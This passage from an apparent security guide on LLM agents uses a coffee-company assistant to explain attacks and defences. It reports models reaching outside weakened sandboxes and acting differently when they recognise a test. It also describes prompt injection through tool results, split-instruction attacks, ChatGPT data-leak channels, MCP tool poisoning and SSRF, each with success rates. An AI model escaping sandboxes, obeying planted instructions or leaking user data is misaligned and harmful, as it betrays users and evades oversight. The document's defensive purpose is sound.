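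### How often models reach outside a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic's Siren test measures what its models do when a sandbox has a security flaw. The models get routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, and something outside the sandbox would help them finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*).

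The test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The helpful item may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may stress urgency or include an instruction to search, but it never includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems. The models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's finished products.

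Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable grounds to think this was allowed. 杨 reports that the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios. They used outside resources without such grounds in 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

The newer models still test the boundary fairly often, but they rarely misuse what they find. Anthropic hasn't fully established why, but it thinks training them to respect limits may have helped.

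The scenarios are designed to tempt the model, so these rates can't be applied to all the tasks an agent performs in a week. The models may also behave better because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 43% of transcripts from a separate behavioural audit. Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

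The behaviour has also appeared without a planted lure. While testing Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

In Siren, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96% when the system prompt clearly described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked a permission. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, and used a separate check, called auto mode, to compare each command with the user's intentions before it ran. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models tested. 杨 notes Anthropic's caution that these measures don't replace configuring the sandbox properly and fixing its flaws.

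### Instructions planted in tool results

An attacker can cause damage through the same tools by writing text that one of them will return. The coffee company's order lookup, for example, returns the gift message the buyer typed at checkout. An attacker could place an order and type an instruction to refund the full price as the gift message. When an employee later asks the assistant about the delivery date, the message enters the context, and the model may issue the refund in its next output.

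AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, lets researchers compare agents on attacks of this kind. It contains 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or making payments, and 629 security tests that plant an instruction in tool outputs. It measures both whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack achieved its goal. Both measures are needed because an agent that refused every task would be secure but useless. The original attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases.

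Newer models do better on tests like these. *Overview* describes how the rate of successful injections fell from about 20% to near zero by the time of Mythos Preview. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Gray Swan's 15-attempt test of GPT-6 Astra was less reassuring.

An attacker's chances also depend on what they learn from each attempt. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that worked with email, Slack or the code-hosting site GitHub. They tested each of seven models on 81 combinations of an ordinary task and an attacker's goal, such as sending out private data or deleting something. The attacker could write some of the content that the tools returned, but couldn't change the user's request or the system prompt.

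The attack splits a harmful instruction into two incomplete pieces, hides them in a long stretch of harmless text, and adds a cue that gets the agent to put them together. A program runs the attack on the agent, one language model judges how close it came to succeeding, and another rewrites the pieces. These steps repeat until the attack succeeds or stops improving, with at most 129 runs.

The study compared this with two simpler attacks. In one, the split instruction stayed fixed. In the other, the attacker improved the wording in the same way but kept the instruction whole. The table gives the share of the 81 combinations in which the attacker's goal came about:

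| Model | Split, fixed wording | Whole, adapted wording | Split, adapted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.7% | 46.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.7% | 54.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.6% | 37.0% | 91.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 7.4% | 23.5% | 72.8% |
| **Average** | **5.1%** | **32.8%** | **61.4%** |

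A test with only the fixed attack would have made all seven models look fairly safe. Qwen-3.6-27B would have looked safe even against a determined attacker using complete instructions, which succeeded 9.9% of the time, but the adapted pieces succeeded more than seven times as often.

On the four models where the method had gained most, an instruction split into pieces never succeeded without the long harmless text, but succeeded 75.3% of the time with it. The extra text did not help when the instruction was left whole. The attack also worked when the pieces arrived in separate tool results, where the longest version succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. A filter that inspects each of those results separately would not find a complete command.

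These figures are for a persistent attacker who can practise on a copy of the agent, so they can't be compared directly with rates for a single attempt. Success rates also varied widely between models. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant model, in at most 14.8% of combinations, and in none when the pieces came in separate results. Lee and colleagues did not test the strongest current models or the stronger defences that other researchers have proposed. In about half of the combinations, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

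### Two ways out of ChatGPT's sandbox

Agents that write and run their own code are harder to restrict than an assistant with a refund tool, because a program can do almost anything its environment allows. ChatGPT runs the code it writes in containers, isolated Linux environments without direct internet access. In 2026 the security firm Check Point found two ways to get data out of them.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) describes a leak through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from the container but left DNS lookups working. Each lookup passes the requested name along a chain of servers, and the last server can belong to the name's owner. A program could therefore hide data in the names it looked up, and an attacker's server could collect it.

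The attacker first had to get instructions into the conversation, perhaps by publishing a prompt presented as a way to improve ChatGPT's answers and waiting for people to paste it in. The attacker could also build the instructions into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. In Check Point's demonstration, a custom GPT acted as a doctor. The user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's assessment.

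ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, but it didn't ask here because neither the model nor the surrounding software treated a lookup as sending data. When the user asked whether the file had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't. The channel worked in both directions, so an attacker could also run commands in the container without the model seeing them. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

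The other route led from one ChatGPT account to another. Check Point Research published it on September 8 as *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*. Programs often need additional software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal service while blocking internet access. Containers from different accounts couldn't contact each other, but they all used this service. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, any container could attach text to an item in the service, and any other container could read it.

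eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) describes an attack in which an attacker could leave a task in a service that ChatGPT could access. The victim's session also needed an instruction to look for the task. That instruction could come from a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it, carried out the hidden task and left the result in the service for the attacker to collect. In the demonstration, the task was to retrieve email data from the victim's connected Gmail account.

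Unlike the cases in which an agent found another user's login in shared memory, each session here used only its own user's permissions, so Gmail had no basis for blocking access. Medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the victim's only clue was a label beside the answer, and that ChatGPT recorded this label only after reading the data. OpenAI has since taken the internal service out of use. According to medianet, Check Point traces the Hugging Face break-in to the same shared service.

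In both designs, OpenAI had closed the obvious routes for data to leave but left open a supporting service that the containers needed. Neither fix depended on making the model better at recognising attacks. New routes keep turning up. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) describes another leak, in which a pop-up window escaped the sandbox where ChatGPT previews web pages. This got around Lockdown Mode, a setting that puts stricter limits on how data can leave. OpenAI fixed that flaw on September 18.

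### Limits that hold when the model is wrong

The coffee company can't prevent every bad tool call, but it can limit in advance what a bad call can do. The most basic control is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its current task needs. The assistant can refund returned items without a general connection to the payment service, which might also let it change prices or pay suppliers. Least privilege makes more work for developers, who have to build a narrow tool for each task and extend it whenever customers need something new.

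The refund tool should also have only the permissions of the customer who is asking. The software can identify the customer from the login session and give the tool access only to that customer's orders. The model then never supplies a customer number, and if it supplies a wrong order number, the tool still can't access anyone else's purchase. This wouldn't have protected the Gmail user in Check Point's demonstration, because the hidden task used that user's own access.

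The company can also reduce the number of arguments. It knows what the grinder cost, so the software can look up the price instead of taking an amount from the model, which removes the confusion between euros and cents. The software can check the remaining arguments, the order number and the item, against the return that the warehouse registered. This check would also catch a refund on the wrong one of two identical purchases. Free text is much harder to check, because no simple rule can confirm that an email is appropriate or that a program is harmless.

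A support assistant can answer many questions just by reading data. If developers provide separate tools for reading and writing, a conversation can start with only the order lookup, and the software can add the refund tool once the customer has registered a return. A gift message read during an ordinary delivery enquiry then can't trigger a refund. The software can also ask a person before taking actions with serious consequences, as ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting does for connected apps.

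Tools meant for reading still need limits. The hidden task in the Gmail demonstration only read messages, and ShadowLeak sent data out through a tool for opening web pages. Developers should therefore classify a tool by all the effects it can have. Fetching a web page counts as writing if the model can choose the address.

The company can delay some actions and make others reversible. It could hold each refund for an hour before paying it, though customers would notice the wait. It could mark records as deleted for 30 days before erasing them. Backups help only if the agent's credential can't delete them too. A delay also gives staff a chance to stop an email, but they can't recall one that has arrived, or data that has leaked.

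Spending limits reduce the loss when an agent repeats a mistake. A limit per refund isn't enough, because 1,000 wrong refunds of €89 come to €89,000. With a daily limit of €2,000, the software would stop after 22 refunds, at €1,958. If the company sets the daily limit too low, a product recall could use it up by mid-morning and leave honest customers waiting for an employee. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also warn of expensive tool loops and "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the bill for the service itself. A cap on the number of calls per conversation limits both.

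An ordinary network fault can also cause repeated calls. If the payment service issues a refund but its reply gets lost, the model may receive an error and try again. The software can prevent a second refund by attaching the same reference number to both requests, provided the payment service ignores any request whose reference it has already processed.

The refund tool needs a connection only to the payment service, not to the internet. If the company later lets an agent run code, it should block all outgoing traffic by default and permit individual destinations. Check Point's findings show the block has to cover name lookups, package services and anything else the container can contact, including services inside the company's own network. Each customer's container could have its own package store, or use a shared one that containers can read but not change. Developers can test the block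 by running a program inside the container that tries to send out a harmless marker by every available route. They need to repeat the test whenever they add a service, because containers that have no use for the new service may still be able to reach it.

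## MCP: tools and data supplied by other systems

The coffee company's customers often ask where their parcels are. The delivery firm has this information, so the company connects its assistant to a tracking tool that the firm offers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026).

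The company wrote the refund tool's description, which the model reads, and the code that handles the call. The delivery firm writes both for the tracking tool and can change them later.

### From connection to result

In MCP, the host is the LLM application, here the support assistant. The client is the part of the host that communicates with a server. The server is a program that offers tools and can also offer documents. A remote server runs on someone else's computers. A local server runs on the same machine as the host. The host starts it as a separate program and exchanges messages with it through stdio, the standard text channels between programs.

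Under the protocol's current version, dated July 28, 2026, the tracking tool works like this:

1. The client contacts the delivery firm's server. It can ask what the server supports, but doesn't have to.
2. If the server requires authorisation, an employee of the coffee company logs in to the delivery firm and approves the connection. The client receives a token, a string that proves it has permission.
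3. The client asks for the list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and arguments.
4. The host adds this list to the model's context, typically as part of the system prompt.
5. A customer asks about a parcel. The model writes a tool call, and the client sends it to the server.
6. The delivery firm's code looks up the parcel and returns a result, which the host adds to the context.

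In simplified form, the request in step 5 looks like this:

```
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: track_parcel
Authorization: Bearer (the token from step 2)

{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "track_parcel",
              "arguments": { "parcel_id": "P-2093" } } }
```

Outsiders' text enters the context twice, in steps 4 and 6. The tool description enters before any customer asks about a parcel and stays there while the model answers unrelated questions, such as those about refunds or descaling. If the host puts the description in the system prompt, it also gets the highest rank in the instruction hierarchy, even though an outsider wrote it.

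### Tool descriptions that mislead the model

A malicious server can hide instructions for the model in a tool's description, an attack called tool poisoning. In the simplest version, the model calls the malicious tool, so a monitor that watches tool calls may detect the attack. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the model never needs to call that tool. The tool's description leads the model to misuse a legitimate tool from another server. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to read a file, and the agent uses a trusted file tool to overwrite the user's private login key.

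A dishonest tracking server could do the same to the coffee company with a tool description that made the model issue a refund whenever a customer asked about a late parcel. The company's records would show a call to its own refund tool but none to the tracking server.

The researchers automated the writing of these descriptions. One model drafted them, another tested them on practice requests, and a third judged whether they looked malicious. The drafting model then used the feedback to improve them. On 548 test cases based on real MCP servers, the automated attack succeeded against GPT-3.5-turbo 84.2% of the time, compared with 48.2% for descriptions written by hand. Automation raised the success rate against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by less than two percentage points.

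The Qwen3 models allow a comparison by size and with step-by-step reasoning turned off or on:

| Model | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.8% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.5% | 45.3% |

Reasoning made all three models more vulnerable, by 29 to 41 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models pay more attention to tool descriptions, including false ones. The attack worked better on the 32B model than on the 8B model, but worse on the largest. That model uses only about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, so total size may be a poor guide to its capability. The researchers ran each test once, left invalid responses out of the success rates, and used models that are now old.

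Scanners missed many of the descriptions. With o1-mini as its judging model, the scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 1.0% of the automatically generated descriptions and 17.2% of the handwritten ones. Another detection method flagged 31.4% of the generated descriptions and 77.4% of the handwritten ones. Stronger judging models caught more, so scanning is worthwhile, but a server that passes a scan may still be unsafe.

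A misleading tool description can also make the model hand over private data. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for such a leak: the agent has to choose the malicious tool, it has to include private context in the arguments, and the tool's code has to send those arguments to the attacker. If the tool runs on a remote server that the attacker controls, the last condition is met automatically because the call itself sends the arguments there.

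ContextLeak trains a model to write tool names and descriptions that lead an agent to choose the tool and send it the user's conversation. The attacker invents users with different conversations and tools, tries each description on a copy of the agent, and rewards the model when the agent chooses the tool and passes it text close to the full context. The trained model's descriptions present the conversation as something the tool needs to work correctly, rather than openly demanding private data.

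The method extracted users' requests, conversation histories and lists of installed tools, and did substantially better than six earlier attacks that the researchers adapted for comparison. It still worked on users unlike the invented ones and on agents running a different model. Scanning the tool descriptions for suspicious instructions doesn't help, because they contain none. Locking files doesn't help either, because the agent itself passes the data to the tool. Models trained to resist such tools often became worse at choosing harmless ones.

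The coffee company can limit this leak because it knows what parcel tracking requires. Its own software can reject any argument except a parcel number of the right length, even if the delivery firm asks for the whole conversation in its tool description. This is harder with a translation or research tool, which needs free text.

### A server that mixes up its customers

A legitimate MCP server can leak data through an ordinary bug. Asana launched an MCP server on May 1, 2025, to let customers search and manage their projects through AI applications. On June 4 it discovered a flaw that could let users see information from other organisations. Asana took the server offline and reopened it on June 17. The flaw affected about 1,000 customers, and Asana said it was not the result of a hack.

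The companies that used Asana's server could not have fixed this flaw, because the faulty separation between tenants was in Asana's code. Similarly, the coffee company can't check how the delivery firm keeps its parcels separate from those of other shops. The coffee company can only limit what it sends and what the connection can reach.

The server's operator can prevent such leaks by identifying the tenant from the token on every request and checking that the tenant owns each record. Identifying the tenant from an argument isn't enough, because the model could supply another company's number.

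Versions of MCP before July 2026 let a server link several requests with a session ID. The July 2026 version has no sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls has to give the model a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back later. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that because a handle is just a string in the conversation, an attacker may be able to use one that they read there or plant through prompt injection.

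This works only if the server treats possession of the handle as permission. When a request arrives for basket 812, the server should check that the user identified by the token owns that basket. A long random handle is harder to guess, but it doesn't help once an attacker has seen it.

Caches need a similar check. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers now have to mark tool lists and documents as public or private, and state how long a client may reuse them. A shared cache may store public results, so if the delivery firm marked one shop's shipping report as public by mistake, the cache could give it to another shop without contacting the server again.

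### One token for every repository

In the GitHub case of May 2025, the server worked as designed, but the agent had too much access. The security firm Invariant Labs tested GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents work with repositories, the folders where programmers keep a project's code. In the demonstration, the agent could access all of the user's repositories, both public and private.

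The attacker posted an issue (normally a problem report) in the user's public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the attacker's instructions in the issue, collected information from the private repositories, and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The leaked information included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

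The server allowed every step because the token permitted it. If the token had covered only the public repository, the attacker could still have made the agent post something foolish, but the agent couldn't have fetched private files through the server. That restriction is inconvenient for programmers who work on several projects at once. The host could instead limit the agent to one repository per conversation and start a new conversation for the next repository. The new conversation shouldn't include text from the old one, because that text could contain an instruction from the public issue.

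### Servers that fetch any address

Some MCP tools fetch a web page or file from an address that the model supplies. If the delivery firm's server accepts the address of a customs form, an attacker could get the model to supply the address of an internal staff database instead. The attacker can't reach that database from outside, but the server may be able to, because it runs inside the firm's network. This flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF) and is much older than MCP.

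Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organizations have fixed the flaw in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five cases. Google's public advisory confirms its case, but many of the details about the others come from Mohiuddin's account.

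Google's server, MCP Toolbox for Databases, did not restrict redirects properly or check the IP address it was connecting to. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10 and fixed it by adding lists of permitted and blocked addresses and protection against DNS rebinding. In that attack, a website's name points to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal address moments later, when the server connects.

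One of the two tools that fetched documents in JPMorgan's MCP server checked the website against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan introduced this flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project, which never fetched an address supplied by the caller.

Mohiuddin predicted in May that unrelated teams would keep making this mistake, and sees the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes show that the mistake isn't confined to small or inexperienced teams. But Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw, and we can't estimate from five confirmed cases what share of MCP servers have it. In a separate draft on MCP security, Mohiuddin describes public reports about servers that control a web browser. If such a server uses someone's normal browser profile, a request to the wrong address can reach accounts that person is already logged in to. As of October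 2026, five US federal MCP servers still had open findings, according to Mohiuddin.

### Tools that change after approval

A server can be harmless when a company reviews it and become dangerous later. In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported this change in postmark-mcp, an unofficial package for sending email through the Postmark service. The first 15 versions had worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address.

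The tool still sent the email, and its name and description didn't have to change, so a company that compared only those with the approved versions could have missed the new code. In other cases, the description itself may be changed to include an instruction for the model.

An MCP client can subscribe to notices that the tool list has changed, and each list comes with a time limit after which the client should fetch it again. These features keep the list current, but they don't establish that the new version is safe, and a dishonest server operator has no reason to send a notice. The host has to compare the lists and decide whether someone needs to approve a changed tool again.

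### How the authorisation rules developed

MCP's first version, dated November 5, 2024, had no general authorisation framework. The next version, dated March 26, 2025, added one based on OAuth 2.1, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without giving it their password.

| Version | Main changes to authorisation |
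|---|---|
| November 2024 | No general framework |
| March 2025 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Separate servers issue the tokens, and each token request names the MCP server it is for |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Clients have to check who issued an authorisation response when it names the issuer, and may not reuse their credentials with another issuer |

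Since the June 2025 version of MCP, an MCP server no longer has to log users in or issue tokens, because a dedicated authorisation server does that (Parecki, 2025). The MCP server only has to check the tokens it receives, so companies can use the login systems they already have.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current procedure. For the parcel tracker, it works as follows:

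1. The delivery firm's MCP server refuses a request without a token and tells the client where to find a document about itself. That document names the authorisation server.
2. The client fetches the authorisation server's details and records its identity.
3. The client opens the employee's browser at that authorisation server. The request names the MCP server that the token is for and includes a fingerprint of a secret that the client has just created.
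4. The employee approves. The authorisation server sends back a one-time code and should also state its own identity.
5. The client compares any stated identity with the one it recorded. It then exchanges the code and its secret for a token.
6. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token was issued for it.

Someone who intercepts the one-time code can't exchange it for a token, because only the client has the secret that matches the fingerprint.

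The identity check in step 5 guards against a mix-up attack. A host may connect to many MCP servers that use different authorisation servers. Without the check, an attacker who controls one of these authorisation servers could trick the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. According to the maintainers' post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) about the July version, this attack is more prevalent in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers. The protection is still incomplete because authorisation servers "should" provide their identity but don't yet have to. If a server neither provides its identity nor indicates that it will, the client may proceed. The maintainers expect to require authorisation servers to provide their identity in a later version.

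The check in step 6 stops one service from using a token meant for another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token not issued for it and forbids it to pass the client's token on to a third service. If the delivery firm's server needs information from a customs agency, it has to get a separate token from the agency's authorisation server. If it passed on the coffee company's token instead, the agency might accept it for something the company never approved.

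A server that connects clients to a third service can also become a confused deputy. This can happen when it uses a single identity with that service for all its clients. If an employee has already approved that identity, the service may skip the approval page when a malicious client later makes a request. The attacker could then get access that the employee never granted. The rules require such a server to ask for consent separately for each client that registers automatically.

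That automatic registration, which let a client register with an authorisation server on the spot, is being phased out. Since November 2025, the preferred method has been for the client to publish its details at a web address and for the authorisation server to fetch them. This creates another SSRF risk, so the authorisation server also has to be careful about which addresses it contacts.

### What the rules leave to developers

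Authorisation is still optional in MCP. The authorisation procedure covers remote servers that use ordinary web connections. A local server takes its credentials from its environment instead, so a user who starts one with a powerful key gives that key to whatever code the server contains. Kale cites a scan in late April 2026 that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet, though some of them may have required a token.

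Developers also decide what each token permits. A scope is a named permission, such as reading parcel records. The protocol lets a client start with few scopes and add more later. If the coffee company's assistant tries to book a collection with a token that only permits tracking, the server can reject the request and identify the missing scope, and the client can then prompt the employee to approve it. But if a server doesn't specify the scopes it needs at the start, the client requests every scope on the server's general list. That list should contain only basic permissions, because if the delivery firm puts every scope on it, the first token will permit everything.

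A valid token also doesn't prove that a server is trustworthy. It lets the server check the client's permission, but the server's descriptions may still be misleading and its code may still copy the data elsewhere. According to Model Context Protocol, one of the project's security group's tasks is to work out how clients can verify a server's identity before calling it. Even a verified identity would show only who runs the server, which was already known in Asana's case.

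The July 2026 version adds more outside material for developers to handle. An extension called MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive page, which the host displays in an isolated frame. Kale warns that an attacker could use one of the server's tools to store a malicious script that would run when another user opens the page. A server can also pause a call and have the host ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files. Because the server writes the question, this step doesn't protect the user from a dishonest server. For serious actions, the host needs to ask the user for its own confirmation, based on the call it is about to send.

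### Design or implementation?

The biggest public dispute over MCP's security is about local servers, which a host starts by running a command from its configuration. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (2026) argues that the official libraries make this dangerous because they run whatever command they receive. If an application lets an outsider change that configuration, perhaps through an unprotected web form or a prompt injection, the outsider can run any program on the machine.

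OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten affected products, three of which had fixes available. It also submitted a test server to 11 MCP directories to see whether they would accept a malicious one, and nine accepted it. Its estimate of 200,000 vulnerable instances is an upper limit, and the 150 million downloads don't mean 150 million installations. The company sells protection against these problems, but its demonstrations don't depend on its estimates.

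According to OX Security, Anthropic declined to change the design, calling the behaviour expected and saying that developers were responsible for checking the input. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives the maintainers' general reasoning, though it isn't a direct reply to OX Security. A local server is a program the user has chosen to run, so a malicious one can already execute code on the machine. The policy states that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

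That reasoning is convincing when a user knowingly installs a local server, but less so when a stranger's text determines the command, because the user didn't choose to run that program. Application developers have to prevent this, but a safer default in the libraries could protect many applications. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic still maintains these reference libraries, although the Linux Foundation now governs MCP.

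OX Security proposes that the libraries should run only commands declared in advance or on an approved list. Upsonic, one of the ten products, already had such a list, but OX Security got around it through the arguments of npx and npm, common programs that can download and run other software. To be safe, a list therefore has to cover the exact package and arguments as well as the program's name.

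Asana's flaw and the unchecked addresses were mistakes in particular servers, and developers could fix them without changing the protocol. MCP's early design lacked an authorisation framework, but the maintainers have largely filled that gap. Misleading tool descriptions are harder to fix, because MCP exists to let a model use tools it has never seen, and the model has to read their descriptions first.

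It is hard to say how much risk MCP adds compared with tools that developers connect directly. Contributors to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) argue that an agent with unrestricted access to a command line is equally exposed whether that tool came through MCP or was built in. In their view, the difference is that MCP makes it easy for users to combine tools from several servers. They argue this without measuring it, and the *MCP-ITP* results can't be used to test it because all the tools in that study came through MCP.

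Researchers could compare MCP with direct connections fairly by giving the same agents the same tools, descriptions and permissions through each, then counting successful attacks. The difference might be small, since the model would read the same text either way. They might find a larger difference in how many tools real users install and where those tools come from, because a developer who has to program every connection will probably make fewer of them and read more of the code.

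### Choosing and restricting servers

The coffee company first has to decide whether it needs the delivery firm's MCP server. If the firm also offers an ordinary programming interface, the company could write its own small tracking tool. It would control the tool's description and arguments, though the results would still come from the delivery firm. This takes more work, and the company would have to repair the tool whenever the interface changed. Writing its own tool makes sense for one parcel-tracking function but less so for 50 services.

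If the company uses the server, someone should find out who runs it, read every tool description and, where possible, inspect the code. A directory listing isn't enough, since nine of 11 directories accepted OX Security's test server. The company should also keep a list of approved servers and have the host block all others, so that employees can't add one without a review. The company can also leave out tools it doesn't need. If the delivery firm offers tracking, address changes and cancellations, the assistant may need only tracking, and leaving out the other two also keeps their descriptions out of the context.

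For a local server, the company should pin the version by installing one exact release and refusing automatic updates. A company that had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would not have received version 1.0.16. But pinning also delays security fixes. A company that had pinned Google's database server at version 1.4.0 would have kept the SSRF flaw until somebody approved the update, so companies that pin versions need a quick way to review urgent releases. Local servers should also run in a sandbox with access to only the files and network addresses they need.

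The company can't pin the code of a remote server, because the delivery firm can replace it at any time. It can save the approved tool descriptions and argument lists, compare them with each new list, and block any tool that has changed until someone has reviewed it. The current protocol recommends that servers return tools in a consistent order, which makes this comparison easier. The comparison won't reveal a change like the one in postmark-mcp if it happens in the remote server's code. The company has to rely on its contract with the delivery firm and on sending as little data as possible to limit that risk.

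The token should work only with the delivery firm's server and permit only parcel tracking. Short-lived tokens limit the damage if someone steals one, but an attacker who controls the server receives each new token. One employee's approval may cover all the coffee company's parcels, so the delivery firm can't tell from the token which customer is asking. The coffee company's own software therefore has to check that a parcel belongs to the logged-in customer before it sends the request. The delivery firm must then check that the parcel belongs to the coffee company.

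A server that fetches web addresses should accept a document number instead whenever possible. If the tool needs a web address, the server should look up the IP address for the hostname, reject internal addresses, and connect to the exact IP address it checked. It has to repeat these steps for every redirect. Network rules that block the server from internal systems it doesn't need add protection if the code misses a case.

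Finally, the company should record every call, with the server, the tool, the arguments, the user and the version of each tool description in the context. Without the descriptions, an investigator looking into a strange refund might never suspect the parcel tracker, because the model didn't call it. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a separate header, so a gateway between the client and the server can block unapproved tools without reading the rest of the message. The gateway must also read the arguments to catch a tool that collects whole conversations.

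The logs will contain customers' names and addresses, so the coffee company has to delete them on schedule and restrict who can read them. The logs cover only the company's side of the connection. MCP has a standard way to attach a tracking number that follows one call through the server and any services behind it, but the company can see what happens there only if the delivery firm records it and agrees to share the records.

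## Why the combination is riskier than its parts

The coffee company's support assistant now has a memory store, document retrieval, an order lookup, a refund tool and another firm's parcel tracker. The company has checked each one separately, but a single attack can pass through several of them. An attacker's instruction might arrive in a tracking result, stay in memory for a month and then cause the assistant to issue a refund, while every component works as designed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviews 116 papers, describes such attacks as authorised actions that do harm only in combination.

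### The lethal trifecta

The best-known dangerous combination comes from Simon Willison, a software developer and one of the people who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that attackers can steal data from an application with these three features:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which is any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model
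- a way to communicate with the outside world that can carry the data

Suppose the coffee company indexes its customer forum, and a stranger posts an instruction there for the assistant to put the current customer's home address into a link to the stranger's website. If the forum isn't in the index, the model never reads the instruction. If the assistant can't access customer accounts, it has no address to put in the link. If it can't display links or contact outside servers, the address stays in the chat. Removing any one of these features blocks the theft, even when the model would have obeyed the instruction.

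Willison listed 17 flaws of this kind in well-known products and noted that the vendors fixed almost all of them by closing the route through which data could leak. Willison argues that this route is usually the easiest of the three parts to remove. Closing it completely can be difficult, though. In July 2026, Willison described a leak in Claude's chat application, which has memories of past conversations and a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had restricted the tool so that Claude couldn't make up an address containing private data, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a website that told Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. Paul learned the user's name, home city and employer from the pages Claude requested. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

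The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). The assistant can still do other kinds of harm after the company removes one of the features:

| Feature removed | Theft through a planted instruction | Unwanted refund | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Blocked | Still possible | Still possible |
| Untrusted content | Blocked | Possible through the model's own error | Possible through the model's own error |
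| Route out | Blocked | Still possible | Still possible |

Meta has proposed a similar rule in which the third feature also includes changing something, such as deleting a file. Willison objected that the rule treats untrusted content plus the power to change things as safe when there is no private data. That combination can still cause harm, as when a gift message triggers a refund. OpenAI similarly warns that in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests, a planted instruction can still change how the model behaves or make its answer less accurate.

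### Poisoned memories that change which tool an agent chooses

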